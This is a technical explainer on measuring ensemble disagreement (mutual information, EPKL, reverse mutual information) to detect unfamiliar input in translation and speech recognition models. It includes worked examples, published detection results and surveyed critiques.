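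Speech recognition also has less data uncertainty. A clear recording normally has one correct transcript, apart from details such as spelling and punctuation, whereas a sentence usually has many correct translations. Familiar recordings should therefore have uniformly low entropy, and an unfamiliar one should stand out, as in the calculation with the narrower bell curve. Summarising, by contrast, has high data uncertainty. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a source sentence restricts the words and grammar of its translation, while one article can have several quite different summaries.

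Measurements on a newer kind of model support this view of speech. *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR* (2026) examined models that start from a block of blanks and fill in the most certain tokens first, rather than writing from left to right. It measured the share of tokens with confidence above a given level. At every level from 0.85 to 0.95, that share was larger for each set of speech recordings than for any of the text tasks, which included translation in two directions, summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. The speech and text models were trained differently, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

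The same comparison included meeting recordings from the AMI collection, which were unfamiliar to the speech model because it was trained on audiobooks. The share of high-confidence tokens fell more for these recordings than for any other speech set. At a confidence level of 0.99, it was below the share for mathematics problems. The unfamiliar recordings made the model less confident, which an entropy-based detector needs in order to flag them.

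Speech models can still be confident and wrong. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) looked for tokens that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, got wrong in noisy recordings with a confidence of at least 0.7. Whisper can also write fluent text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which one version did this for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often producing repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. A detector for speech may therefore miss some unfamiliar recordings, even though the model has no source text to copy.

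## How to calculate disagreement in an ensemble

When the members of an ensemble copy a French sentence, each may be confident, but their confidence may differ because their training data did not determine what they should do with French. Measures of disagreement capture these differences and exclude any uncertainty that all the members share.

### The procedure

Malinin and Gales calculated their scores in four steps:

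1. Train several models on the same data from different random starts.
2. Translate the input once. At every step, average the members' next-token probabilities and run beam search on the average.
3. Take the translations that beam search returns, which researchers call hypotheses. For every step of each hypothesis, record the probabilities that each member gives to the next token.
4. Calculate how much these probabilities disagree, and combine the results into one number for the input.

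Recording the probabilities takes little extra computing, because the ensemble already calculates them to average them. Storing them is harder, because ten members produce 12 million probabilities for a 30-token hypothesis with a vocabulary of 40,000. A practical system would reduce these to a few numbers at each step and keep those with each partial translation.

### Three measures for a single token

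Let P₁, P₂, up to P_M be the members' distributions for the next token, given the same source and the same preceding tokens, and let P̄ be their average. All three common measures use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when P gives a fair probability to a token that Q almost excludes, so swapping P and Q usually changes the result. The measures differ in which distributions they compare:

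- **Mutual information (MI)** is the average of KL(P_m ‖ P̄) over the members m.
- **Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL)** is the average of KL(P_m ‖ P_n) over all pairs of members m and n.
- **Reverse mutual information (RMI)** is the average of KL(P̄ ‖ P_m) over the members m.

Mutual information gets its name because it also measures how much knowing which member made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the token. Malinin and Gales introduced RMI.

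Three simpler quantities are enough to calculate all of these. Let A be the average of the members' entropies, and let H be the entropy of P̄, which is the total uncertainty. Let C be the average cross-entropy, which scores each member's log-probabilities against the averaged prediction:

C = −Σ P̄(y) × (average over m of ln P_m(y))

To find MI, split the logarithm of the ratio, so that KL(P_m ‖ P̄) becomes Σ P_m ln P_m − Σ P_m ln P̄. Averaged over the members, the first sum is −A. In the second sum, averaging turns P_m into P̄, which leaves Σ P̄ ln P̄, or −H. The same steps work for the other two measures, giving

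MI = H − A

EPKL = C − A

RMI = C − H

Subtracting the first line from the second gives EPKL − MI = C − H, which is RMI. The formulas also reduce computation, since EPKL no longer requires comparing each of the M² pairs separately.

Those M² pairs include each member paired with itself, for which the divergence is zero. Some programs may average only over pairs of different members, which multiplies EPKL by M/(M − 1), or about 1.11 for ten members. This does not change how EPKL ranks sentences, but RMI no longer equals EPKL minus MI.

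### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble of two models is partway through copying a French sentence, and only two tokens are possible. Model A gives the next source token a probability of 0.99 and the alternative 0.01. Model B gives them 0.80 and 0.20. The averaged prediction is 0.895 and 0.105, so

H = −(0.895 ln 0.895 + 0.105 ln 0.105) = 0.099 + 0.237 = 0.336

Model A's entropy is 0.056 and model B's is 0.500, which makes the average member entropy 0.278. MI is therefore 0.336 − 0.278 = 0.058.

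For EPKL, the divergences between the two models are

KL(A ‖ B) = 0.99 ln (0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln (0.01/0.20) = 0.181

KL(B ‖ A) = 0.80 ln (0.80/0.99) + 0.20 ln (0.20/0.01) = 0.429

The second divergence is larger because B gives a probability of 0.20 to a token to which A gives a probability near zero. EPKL is the average over all four ordered pairs, including the two that compare a model with itself and contribute zero, so it is (0.181 + 0.429)/4 = 0.152.

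The divergence from the averaged prediction is 0.157 to model A and 0.033 to model B. RMI is the average of these, 0.095, which equals EPKL minus MI apart from rounding.

The next table compares this token with the familiar word from the previous section. Both members give that word's four good translations the same probabilities as before (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). The last row shows the result if both members copy the French token with a probability of 0.99.

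| Case | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI | EPKL | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token, members differ | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.058 | 0.152 | 0.095 |
| Familiar word, members agree | 1.280 | 1.280 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied token, members agree | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total uncertainty ranks the familiar word as by far the most suspicious of the three. The disagreement measures rank the copied token above the familiar word as long as the members differ. Once both members copy with the same confidence, these measures fall to zero, and no other formula based on these probabilities can find a difference between the members.

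Real members never agree exactly, so the last two rows are idealised. If one member gave the four translations probabilities of 0.42, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and the other gave them 0.38, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10, RMI would be about 0.0015. If the two members copied a French token with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, RMI would be about 0.003. The copied token still scores higher, but ordinary differences between sentences could easily obscure such a small gap.

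### How the measures treat very small probabilities

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) proves that EPKL is about twice MI when the members' predictions are close, which means RMI is about equal to MI. These approximations become less accurate as the disagreement grows. In the worked example, EPKL is 2.6 times MI.

MI cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 for two members and 2.30 for ten. EPKL and RMI have no upper limit and become infinite if one member gives a probability of exactly zero to a token to which another member gives a nonzero probability. The usual output layer of a translation model never produces an exact zero, but very small probabilities still strongly affect both measures. If model A in the example gave the alternative token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, MI would rise from 0.058 to 0.072, while RMI would more than double, from 0.095 to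 0.203.

This sensitivity could help with copying, where a confident member may almost exclude a token that others allow. But it can also make a score depend heavily on how accurately the models estimate tiny probabilities, which matter little for translation quality. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the KL divergence between pairs with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The latter is symmetric, has a fixed maximum and, for two models, equals the MI of an ensemble of just those two.

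Alamri and colleagues raise a further objection to RMI. When divergence is measured in RMI's direction, the distribution closest to the members is their normalised geometric mean, not the averaged prediction P̄. The normalised geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the members' probabilities, taking the nth root for n members and rescaling the results to add up to 1. RMI is therefore the sum of the members' spread around the geometric mean and the gap between the two kinds of mean. In the worked example, the spread is 0.068 and the gap is 0.027. Alamri and colleagues regard the gap as a systematic effect rather than genuine disagreement. The objection matters less for a detector, because the gap is zero when the members agree on a sentence and so cannot raise that sentence's score.

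### Which measure splits total uncertainty

Total uncertainty H is the sum of A and MI. The average member entropy A estimates data uncertainty, and MI estimates knowledge uncertainty. Malinin and Gales concluded that only MI gives this split "cleanly". Adding EPKL to A gives C, not H. Adding RMI to H also gives C, but H already includes some disagreement.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, call that conclusion a mistake. They argue that C is itself a proper measure of total uncertainty, and that EPKL splits it just as cleanly. They object that MI compares each member with the averaged prediction as if the average were the truth, even though there may be no plausible model that predicts anything like it.

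They illustrate this with a machine that lights up either red or green when someone presses a button. Suppose we know that the machine always shows the same colour, but not which one. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, which matches neither possible machine. MI is 0.69, while EPKL is infinite, because each possible machine gives zero probability to the colour the other would show. The researchers consider infinity the right answer because knowledge uncertainty could not be greater, and a single press would remove it entirely.

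Much of this dispute is about what "total" should mean. If it means the entropy of the averaged prediction, the usual definition and the one used here, only MI can be added to data uncertainty to give the total. A later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), makes the choice of measure depend on which model predicts and what stands in for the unknown truth. If a randomly chosen member predicts and the average stands in for the truth, the knowledge part is MI. If any member might be the truth, the knowledge part is EPKL when a random member predicts and RMI when the averaged model predicts, as in an ensemble that translates by averaging its members.

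Alamri and colleagues likewise hold that disagreement is not inherently knowledge uncertainty. If a developer plans to use one member but has not decided which, disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the developer always uses the average as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy. A detector can use the score under either description, because it only needs a score that rises on unfamiliar text. The scores are less suitable as absolute measures of what a model has not learned. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also cautions that splitting uncertainty this way can give inconsistent results when the ensemble has only a few members.

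### From single tokens to whole sentences

All three definitions also apply to whole translations if y stands for a complete output rather than a token. The sums run over every possible output, so like the sum for entropy, they have too many terms to compute. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that we shouldn't expect an efficient exact method even for comparing two neural language models. Malinin and Gales instead proposed two ways to estimate the values from a few hypotheses, and *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) later reused their approach for translation.

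The chain-rule estimate calculates MI, EPKL or RMI at each step of a hypothesis, using the full distribution over the vocabulary, and adds up the results. It is based on the chain rule for KL divergence. For two distributions over sentences, p and q, KL(p‖q) is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over preceding tokens drawn from p.

The joint-sequence estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the hypothesis. For RMI, it is

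ln P̄(y) − (average over m of ln P_m(y))

where P̄(y) and P_m(y) are the probabilities of the whole hypothesis under the averaged model and under member m.

The two can give very different results for the same hypothesis. Suppose that a French sentence has 20 tokens and that the probabilities in the worked example apply at every step. Along a complete copy, the chain-rule estimate of RMI is 0.095 per token. The joint-sequence estimate is

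ln 0.895 − (ln 0.99 + ln 0.80)/2 = 0.006

per token. The models disagree only mildly about the copied token itself. Their main disagreement is about the alternative, for which the same calculation gives 0.854. A complete copy never contains the alternative, so the joint-sequence estimate misses most of the disagreement unless other hypotheses include it.

Averaged over many random samples, the two estimates are equal, because 10.5% of the tokens would then be the alternative, and 0.895 × 0.006 + 0.105 × 0.854 is again 0.095. With a single sample of 20 tokens, however, the joint-sequence estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, while the chain-rule estimate would be exactly 0.095 every time. Amini and colleagues prove more generally that, for the divergence between two language models, summing exact token-level divergences along sampled outputs gives the right value on average,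 with variance never higher than that of comparing whole-sequence probabilities. They confirmed the reduction in variance by comparing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews.

Comparing whole-sequence probabilities can produce a negative estimate of the divergence between two models, although the true value is never negative. Joint-sequence RMI avoids this problem because the average of the members' log-probabilities is never greater than the logarithm of their average probability.

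### Why RMI needs only the averaged model

An ensemble normally translates with its averaged model, P̄, so using hypotheses from that model requires no extra computation. They are the right hypotheses for estimating RMI, because every divergence in RMI has P̄ on the left and must therefore be estimated with outputs from P̄. Both estimates of RMI approach the true value as the number of random samples grows.

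MI and EPKL have an individual member on the left side of the KL divergence, so estimating them exactly requires sampling outputs from each member separately. An ensemble of ten would have to decode the input ten more times. Malinin and Gales instead calculated the token-level values of MI and EPKL along hypotheses from the averaged model. They note that drawing more samples does not make this estimate converge to the true value.

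A two-token example shows where the error comes from. Suppose member A starts by copying with probability 0.9 and member B with probability 0.1. If the first token is a copy, A gives the next source token a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.5, and each gives the remaining probability to one other token. If the first token is a translation, both members give the same probabilities for the second token.

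The MI of the first token is 0.368. Half of the samples from the averaged model begin with a copy, and in those samples the MI of the second token is 0.193 if both members are weighted equally. The chain-rule estimate therefore approaches 0.368 + 0.193/2, or 0.46. But an output that begins with a copy is nine times as likely to have come from A as from B. The exact calculation weights the members accordingly, which reduces the MI of the second token to 0.104 and the MI of the whole output to 0.42.

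One could correct this bias by weighting each sample by P_m(y)/P̄(y), its probability under a member divided by its probability under the averaged model. However, if the ensemble averages token by token, each weight is a product of per-token ratios, and a few samples may dominate the result for a long sentence. The uncorrected estimates can still be useful for detection, since a biased score can rank sentences well. The advantage of RMI is that its estimate takes little computation and also approximates a known quantity.

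### Averaging per token or per sequence

There are two ways to combine the members into one model. Averaging per token takes the mean of the members' probabilities at each step and multiplies these means across the sentence. Averaging per sequence multiplies each member's probabilities across the sentence, then takes the mean of these products.

In the two-token example, averaging per token gives the complete copy a probability of 0.5 × 0.745, or 0.37. Averaging per sequence gives it (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5)/2, or 0.47. The per-sequence method gives more weight to members that assigned higher probability to the preceding tokens. After the first copied token, A has nine times the weight of B, and the averaged probability of copying the next token is 0.94 instead of 0.745. Over a long copy, the averaged prediction comes to resemble that of the member most likely to copy.

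The difference can be large in other settings too. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author, and multiplied its predictions to find completions that were probable under both. Combining token by token favoured bland answers such as "a great guy", because their opening words suit both prompts. Combining whole strings favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan". The researchers then compared the results with those from a prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The correlation was 0.96 for whole strings and 0.09 for the token-by-token method. Multiplying favours agreement more strongly than averaging does, so these figures do not apply directly to translation ensembles.

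Only per-sequence averaging fully matches the definitions of MI, EPKL and RMI for whole sentences, because it assumes that each output comes from a single member. Malinin and Gales nevertheless translated with the per-token average, which scored slightly higher on BLEU (30.1 against 29.9 for English to German). They suspect that it suits beam search, which also works token by token. The uncertainty scores can use either average, regardless of which one produced the translations, but the RMI estimates keep their guarantee only if the samples and the scores use the same average.

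Practical limits may also influence the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that averaging per token requires running all the members together, which is difficult if they do not fit on one graphics processor. It is also impossible with commercial services that do not provide token probabilities.

### Weighting the hypotheses in a beam

The guarantees for RMI assume random samples, but translation systems generally use beam search. In a random sample, a probable output appears more often than an improbable one. In a beam, each hypothesis appears only once, so Malinin and Gales gave each hypothesis b a weight based on its probability:

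π_b = P̄(y_b)^(1/T) / (sum of P̄(y_k)^(1/T) over all hypotheses k in the beam)

The temperature T controls how much the weights depend on the probabilities. At T = 1, the weights are proportional to the probabilities. Higher temperatures make the weights more equal.

Suppose a beam contains a complete copy with a probability of 0.004 and two other hypotheses with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. Their RMI values per token are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20.

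| Temperature | Weight of the copy | Weights of the other two | Combined RMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 and 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 and 0.27 | 0.075 |

At T = 1, the confident copy has most of the weight, which keeps the score low. At T = 10, most of the weight goes to the less probable hypotheses, on which the members disagree more, and the score is more than three times as high. Malinin and Gales used T = 10 for translation, where it improved detection, and T = 1 for speech recognition, where higher values made detection worse. They suggest that this is because a sentence has several good translations, each of which carries information, while a recording has only one correct transcript.

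The weighted result is only a rough estimate of RMI at any temperature. Beam search always returns the same few hypotheses and omits nearly all the others, and the weights cannot correct for the missing ones. At T = 10, the weights are no longer meant to match the probabilities, so the score is best treated as a detection rule that a developer has to tune on examples.

### Dividing by length

Summed disagreement, like summed entropy, tends to be higher for long sentences. A 40-token translation with an RMI of 0.05 per token has a total of 2.0, while a 10-token translation with 0.15 per token has a total of only 1.5. Malinin and Gales therefore divided each hypothesis's total by its number of tokens, L_b. The chain-rule score for an input is then

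u(x) = Σ_b π_b × (1/L_b) × (sum of RMI over the tokens of hypothesis b)

The joint-sequence score replaces the sum over tokens with the difference in log-probabilities. Malinin and Gales derived both estimates for outputs of a fixed length. When lengths vary, dividing each hypothesis's score by its length makes the averages of the two estimates no longer exactly equal, but both are still usable as scores.

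Dividing by length also dilutes strong disagreement that is confined to a few tokens. If the members of an ensemble differ by 2 nats on one token of a 40-token copy and agree on the rest, the score is only 0.05. A longer copy is more likely to contain a token that the models fail to copy, and they disagree sharply on such tokens. Malinin and Gales suggest this is probably why dividing by length, which generally helped, did not help when their English-German ensemble was given French input.

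## How well ensemble disagreement finds unfamiliar text

Malinin and Gales applied the disagreement measures to the same sentences on which entropy had failed. In their English-German ensemble, MI, EPKL and RMI tended to be higher for French and German sentences than for ordinary English ones. In the English-French ensemble, the measures worked even better on French sentences, but most of them failed on German ones.

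### Results in ordinary decoding

The table gives the ROC-AUC of each score. Each score combines five hypotheses per sentence at a temperature of 10 and is divided by length, so the figures for total uncertainty differ slightly from the single-hypothesis figures given earlier.

| Models | Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | MI | EPKL | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
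| English-German | Audiobook transcripts | 66.0% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| English-German | Scrambled English | 82.9% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| English-German | French | 27.1% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| English-German | German | 40.8% | 76.1% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| English-French | Audiobook transcripts | 65.4% | 79.1% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| English-French | Scrambled English | 93.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
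| English-French | French | 57.2% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| English-French | German | 13.1% | 38.9% | 42.7% | 45.4% | 67.8% |

RMI detected foreign text better than MI in every case, and EPKL, the sum of the two, performed in between. This may be because RMI is more sensitive to very small probabilities.

Disagreement helped less with audiobook transcripts. The average negative log-probability of the hypotheses, which does not compare ensemble members, scored 74.1% for the English-German models, against 75.0% for the best disagreement score. For the English-French models, the figures were 79.2% and 83.6%.

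Even the better results allow many mistakes. Suppose that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar sentences follow bell curves of equal width, and that a developer sets the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary English sentences. The detector would then catch about 84% of unfamiliar sentences at a ROC-AUC of 96.9%, 54% at 89.2% and 32% at 79.6%. The results also come from a single ensemble for each language pair, so they do not show how much the ROC-AUC would vary if someone trained ten new models.

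In speech recognition, where copying is impossible, disagreement gave almost no advantage. On French speech, total uncertainty and all the disagreement measures scored at least 99.7%. On meeting recordings, the best total-uncertainty score was 97.9% and the best disagreement score was 97.4%.

### When the whole ensemble copies

The members of an ensemble can disagree even while they copy. In the forced-output test described earlier, all the members were confident, but some were more confident than others. When the researchers made the English-German models copy German sentences, entropy scored 22.4% and chain-rule RMI scored 67.1%. When the English-French models were made to copy English sentences, the scores were 39.4% and 87.4%.

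For the English-French models given German, these differences were too small. A chain-rule RMI of 45.4% means the members usually disagreed slightly less about German than about ordinary English. Total uncertainty was also lowest here, at 13.1%, as expected from very confident copying.

Malinin and Gales suggest as one explanation that copying is so strong for an unfamiliar language that it drastically affects even the measures of disagreement. This is a conjecture, because their forced-output tests did not include German copies for these models, so they did not isolate the effect of copying in the one case where disagreement failed.

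They do not spell out a further step that would complete the explanation. All ten members learned from the same sentence pairs, so if those pairs teach copying strongly enough, every member learns it. If two members give the copied token probabilities of 0.999 and 0.998, the RMI for that token is about 0.0001. In the previous section's example, two members that differed slightly over a familiar word had an RMI of 0.0015. Ordinary variation between members can therefore exceed their disagreement about a copy, which reverses the ranking.

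An unfamiliar language alone does not cause this failure. French was just as unfamiliar to the English-German models, yet RMI detected it moderately well. The English-French models had 40.8 million training pairs, while the English-German models had 4.5 million. If copies made up 1.1% to 2.0% of each corpus, the range that Ott and colleagues measured in similar data, the English-French corpus contained at least 450,000 copies and the English-German corpus at most 90,000. The English-French models also trained for about four times as many steps. Either difference could have made copying more uniform across the members, but separating their effects would require training ensembles on corpora of different sizes with the same share of copies.

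Malinin and Gales suggest that the English-French models did better on transcripts, scrambled text and French because their training corpus was larger. More training data could thus improve detection in most cases while still making the ensemble members all copy text in a third language. Malinin and Gales conclude that developers need to eliminate copying because it compromises the uncertainty scores.

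### More hypotheses and a higher temperature

Joint-sequence RMI depended heavily on using more than one hypothesis. With German input to the English-French models, it scored 39.2% with the best hypothesis alone and 67.8% with five. For the English-German models, its score rose from 70.9% to 79.6% on French and from 76.0% to 89.2% on German. Chain-rule RMI gained 1.5 to 5 percentage points on foreign text.

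The previous section's example suggests why additional hypotheses help joint-sequence RMI more than chain-rule RMI. A complete copy had a joint-sequence RMI of only 0.006 per token, because the copy contained none of the alternatives on which the members disagreed most. A 20-token hypothesis that departs from the copy once would score about 0.048, more than eight times as much. Chain-rule RMI already includes the alternatives at every step, so additional hypotheses add less information.

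The forced-output test is consistent with this. It allowed only one output per sentence, and on forced German copies, joint-sequence RMI scored 41.0%, compared with 67.1% for chain-rule RMI.

Adding more hypotheses helped little without a higher temperature. Malinin and Gales found the improvement at a temperature of 1 "unsatisfying". Raising the temperature helped joint-sequence RMI most.

These settings work well for finding unfamiliar text, but not for finding bad translations of familiar text. The researchers also ranked news translations by each score and replaced the most uncertain ones with human references, to see how quickly average quality rose. On a scale where 0% is a random order and 100% is a perfect one, the average negative log-probability of the best hypothesis scored 45.8% for English to German, while the disagreement measures scored between 25.6% and 28.9%. Adding hypotheses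 made little difference or worsened the results, and a higher temperature made them far worse. The quality of a translation depends on its own words, and information about other possible translations makes that quality harder to judge.

### Why the averaging rule matters

Calculating the scores with per-sequence instead of per-token averaging hardly affected RMI but ruined MI. For the English-German models given French, the scores changed as follows:

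| Measure | Per-token averaging | Per-sequence averaging |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 65.2% | 23.4% |
| EPKL | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| RMI, chain-rule | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| RMI, joint-sequence | 79.6% | 80.7% |

MI fell from 96.7% to 72.1% even on scrambled English. Malinin and Gales write that it is unclear why per-token averaging gives more robust uncertainty scores and slightly better translations.

The formulas suggest an explanation for the scores. MI is total uncertainty, H, minus the average member entropy, A. Under per-sequence averaging, H gives more weight to members that assigned high probability to the preceding tokens. The published formula for A still weights all members equally, so H and A use different mixtures of the members.

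In the earlier example, member A has just copied a token with probability 0.9 and member B with probability 0.1. If member A copies the next token with probability 0.99 and member B with 0.5, per-token averaging gives an MI of 0.19, an EPKL of 0.56 and an RMI of 0.37. Per-sequence averaging changes these to −0.15, 0.11 and 0.26. True mutual information can't be negative, but this MI is, because member A mostly determines the entropy of the combined prediction (H) while member B still counts for half of the average entropy (A).

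RMI avoids the problem because its formula does not contain A. EPKL contains A but not H, and in the example it keeps more of its value than MI. The losses on French follow the same order. MI loses 42 percentage points, EPKL loses 21 and chain-rule RMI loses 1. This explanation assumes the researchers' program followed the published formula exactly, and it does not account for the difference in translation quality.

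### Dividing by length

Dividing MI, EPKL and RMI by the number of tokens improved detection in every test except the one that gave French input to the English-German models. The table shows RMI for these models with and without this division.

| Unfamiliar input | Chain-rule, divided by length | Chain-rule, undivided | Joint-sequence, divided by length | Joint-sequence, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
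| Audiobook transcripts | 72.6% | 61.2% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| Scrambled English | 96.9% | 89.1% | 96.5% | 92.1% |
| French | 74.8% | 83.0% | 79.6% | 87.7% |
| German | 82.1% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 85.8% |

As noted earlier, Malinin and Gales attribute the exception to occasional tokens that the models fail to copy.

A simpler explanation is that the French outputs are longer. The French news sentences average 32.1 words and the English ones 27.0, and a vocabulary built from English and German tends to split French words into more pieces. A score not divided by length therefore adds up more terms for French, even if the members disagree no more about each token. The audiobook transcripts average 20.1 words, and undivided scores did much worse on them. Undivided entropy also did far better on French, at 63.7% instead of 27.1%, although an occasional uncopied token could raise entropy too.

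If length is the main cause, the undivided score partly detects long sentences, so it would do worse on short French sentences and wrongly flag long English ones. Comparing French and English outputs of equal length would distinguish the two explanations.

### Simpler measures of disagreement

Malinin and Gales also tried measures with less theory behind them. One is the variance, across ensemble members, of the log-probability each member assigns to a hypothesis. Averaged over five hypotheses and not divided by length, it scored 89.4% on French for the English-German models, above the best RMI result of 87.7%. It compared less well on scrambled English, at 91.5%, and on transcripts, at 66.5%. Information-theoretic measures were more consistent across kinds of text, but not always the best.

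Comparing the members' finished translations worked poorly. Each member translated the sentence separately, and low BLEU overlap between the translations counted as a sign of unfamiliar text. This method scored 46.8% on French and 36.1% on German. If several members copy a sentence, their outputs are nearly identical, and the comparison ignores the differences in probability that RMI uses.

### Does disagreement measure missing knowledge?

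Disagreement can be a useful warning even if it is not a sound measure of what a model has not learned. Researchers often treat success at detecting unfamiliar inputs as evidence that a score measures knowledge uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an input from a source the model has never encountered is a typical case of ignorance, so a good measure should be higher for it. In the paper's tests with photographs, ensembles clearly outperformed a single model at recognising images from very different collections. The single model was highly competitive at identifying its own likely errors, much as total uncertainty was in translation.

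Knowledge uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and it is usually measured by MI. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a fundamental objection by proving that this definition and this measure conflict. Young's example has two types of question. The answers to the first type are coin flips, while all questions of the second type share one answer, which a hidden coin flip settled in advance. The training data contains only the first type, so it leaves the answer to the second type completely uncertain. The MI between the hidden flip and that answer is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. More training examples of the first type would never reduce this MI, but a single example of the second type would reduce it to zero.

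Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends MI on the grounds that it captures how much further data could reduce uncertainty about a prediction. Young argues that defences of this kind must specify which data, and therefore separates knowledge uncertainty that more data of the same kind can remove from knowledge uncertainty that only data from another source can remove.

French input to an English-German model is close to the second case, since French-German pairs would help far more than additional English-German ones. The distinction affects what a developer should do about a flagged sentence, but is no reason to stop flagging it. In Young's example, MI is high exactly where the training data do not determine the answer.

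### How training shapes disagreement

That MI is defined for an ideal learner who considers every possibility consistent with the data. Young separately objects to estimating it from trained networks, because their disagreement depends on the training procedure. If training determines a single best predictor, every network approaches it and the disagreement disappears, however much remains unknown. In one experiment, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true MI stayed at 0.368.

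If many predictors fit the training data perfectly, disagreement instead reflects the random starting parameters. For a simple linear model, Young shows that the variance of the members' predictions for an input x is

α² × ‖P_N x‖²

where α is the spread of the starting parameters and P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Ensembles of 256 such models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Since a developer can choose α freely, the size of the disagreement says nothing definite about how much remains unknown.

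This formula shows that a poor measure of missing knowledge can still rank inputs well, which is encouraging for detection. Changing α multiplies every score by the same number, so their order and the ROC-AUC stay the same. The other factor is zero for inputs made up entirely of directions in the training data and grows as an input departs from them. The formula is only suggestive for translation models, which are far from linear.

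The disappearance of disagreement is more worrying. Young's proof assumes that training rewards good predictions on the input in question, and English-German training does not do this for French sentences. Young considers an ordinary ensemble closer to the case with many possible predictors. But a corpus with many copies could also make disagreement disappear, by training every member to respond to foreign text in the same way.

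### When several answers are right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that ensemble disagreement no longer reliably indicates knowledge uncertainty when a question has several correct answers, as they say is the case in translation. They define knowledge uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's prediction. When only one answer is right, high disagreement, measured as mutual information (MI), is a reliable sign of error. MI cannot exceed the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, so when MI is high, that prediction is too spread out to give the right answer a high probability.

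When a sentence has several good translations, a spread-out prediction may be exactly correct. Suppose each of four models always gives a different one of the four good translations of the committee sentence. MI is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the highest value possible for four members. But the averaged prediction gives each translation a probability of 0.25, which matches the true distribution in that example, so the ensemble has no knowledge uncertainty by this definition.

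Low MI does not guarantee a good prediction either. Even for questions with one answer, Tomov and colleagues show only that low MI probably means a small error, provided the members are accurate on average. Members that are accurate on familiar sentences may not be accurate on French.

To test their argument, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several answers and estimated the true distribution of answers from how often facts occur together in text. For a question about the fire triangle, they counted 31 occurrences for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The uncertainty scores they tested were close to random at showing how far a language model's answers were from these distributions.

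Detecting unfamiliar text is easier because disagreement only has to be usually higher on such text. It does not have to measure errors in the distribution of good translations. Members trained on the same data should mostly divide their probability among the valid translations in similar ways, unlike the four models in the example. The results on scrambled English support this, since MI scored 96.7% for the English-German ensemble even though translation has many right answers. The objection is more serious when disagreement is used to find bad translations of familiar sentences.

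*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate ambiguity signal to uncertainty scores improved error prediction with every model and dataset tested. The best ROC-AUC on a set of trivia questions was 90.4%. The experiments used only English questions, and the method needs training examples labelled for ambiguity.

### Disagreement in larger models

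Ensemble members tend to disagree less as the models get larger. Kirsch's explanation is that a wide network may act like an ensemble, averaging many models within it, and averages of more models are more alike. When Kirsch grouped 24 image-recognition networks into larger and larger sub-ensembles, the groups disagreed less, and their disagreement slowly became less effective at detecting unfamiliar images.

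By contrast, widening the individual networks in ensembles that recognise handwritten digits slightly raised the ROC-AUC for detecting pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed stable. Disagreement fell on both the clothing and the familiar digits. A disagreement threshold chosen for small networks would therefore miss more unfamiliar inputs in larger ones, even though the ranking of inputs improved.

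Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found the same trend in text. They measured disagreement as the average divergence from the members' normalised geometric mean to each member, which is one of the two parts into which Alamri and colleagues split RMI. Disagreement fell by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size, depending on the model family. The avoidable error that remained after pooling the members fell faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error as models became larger, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable error.

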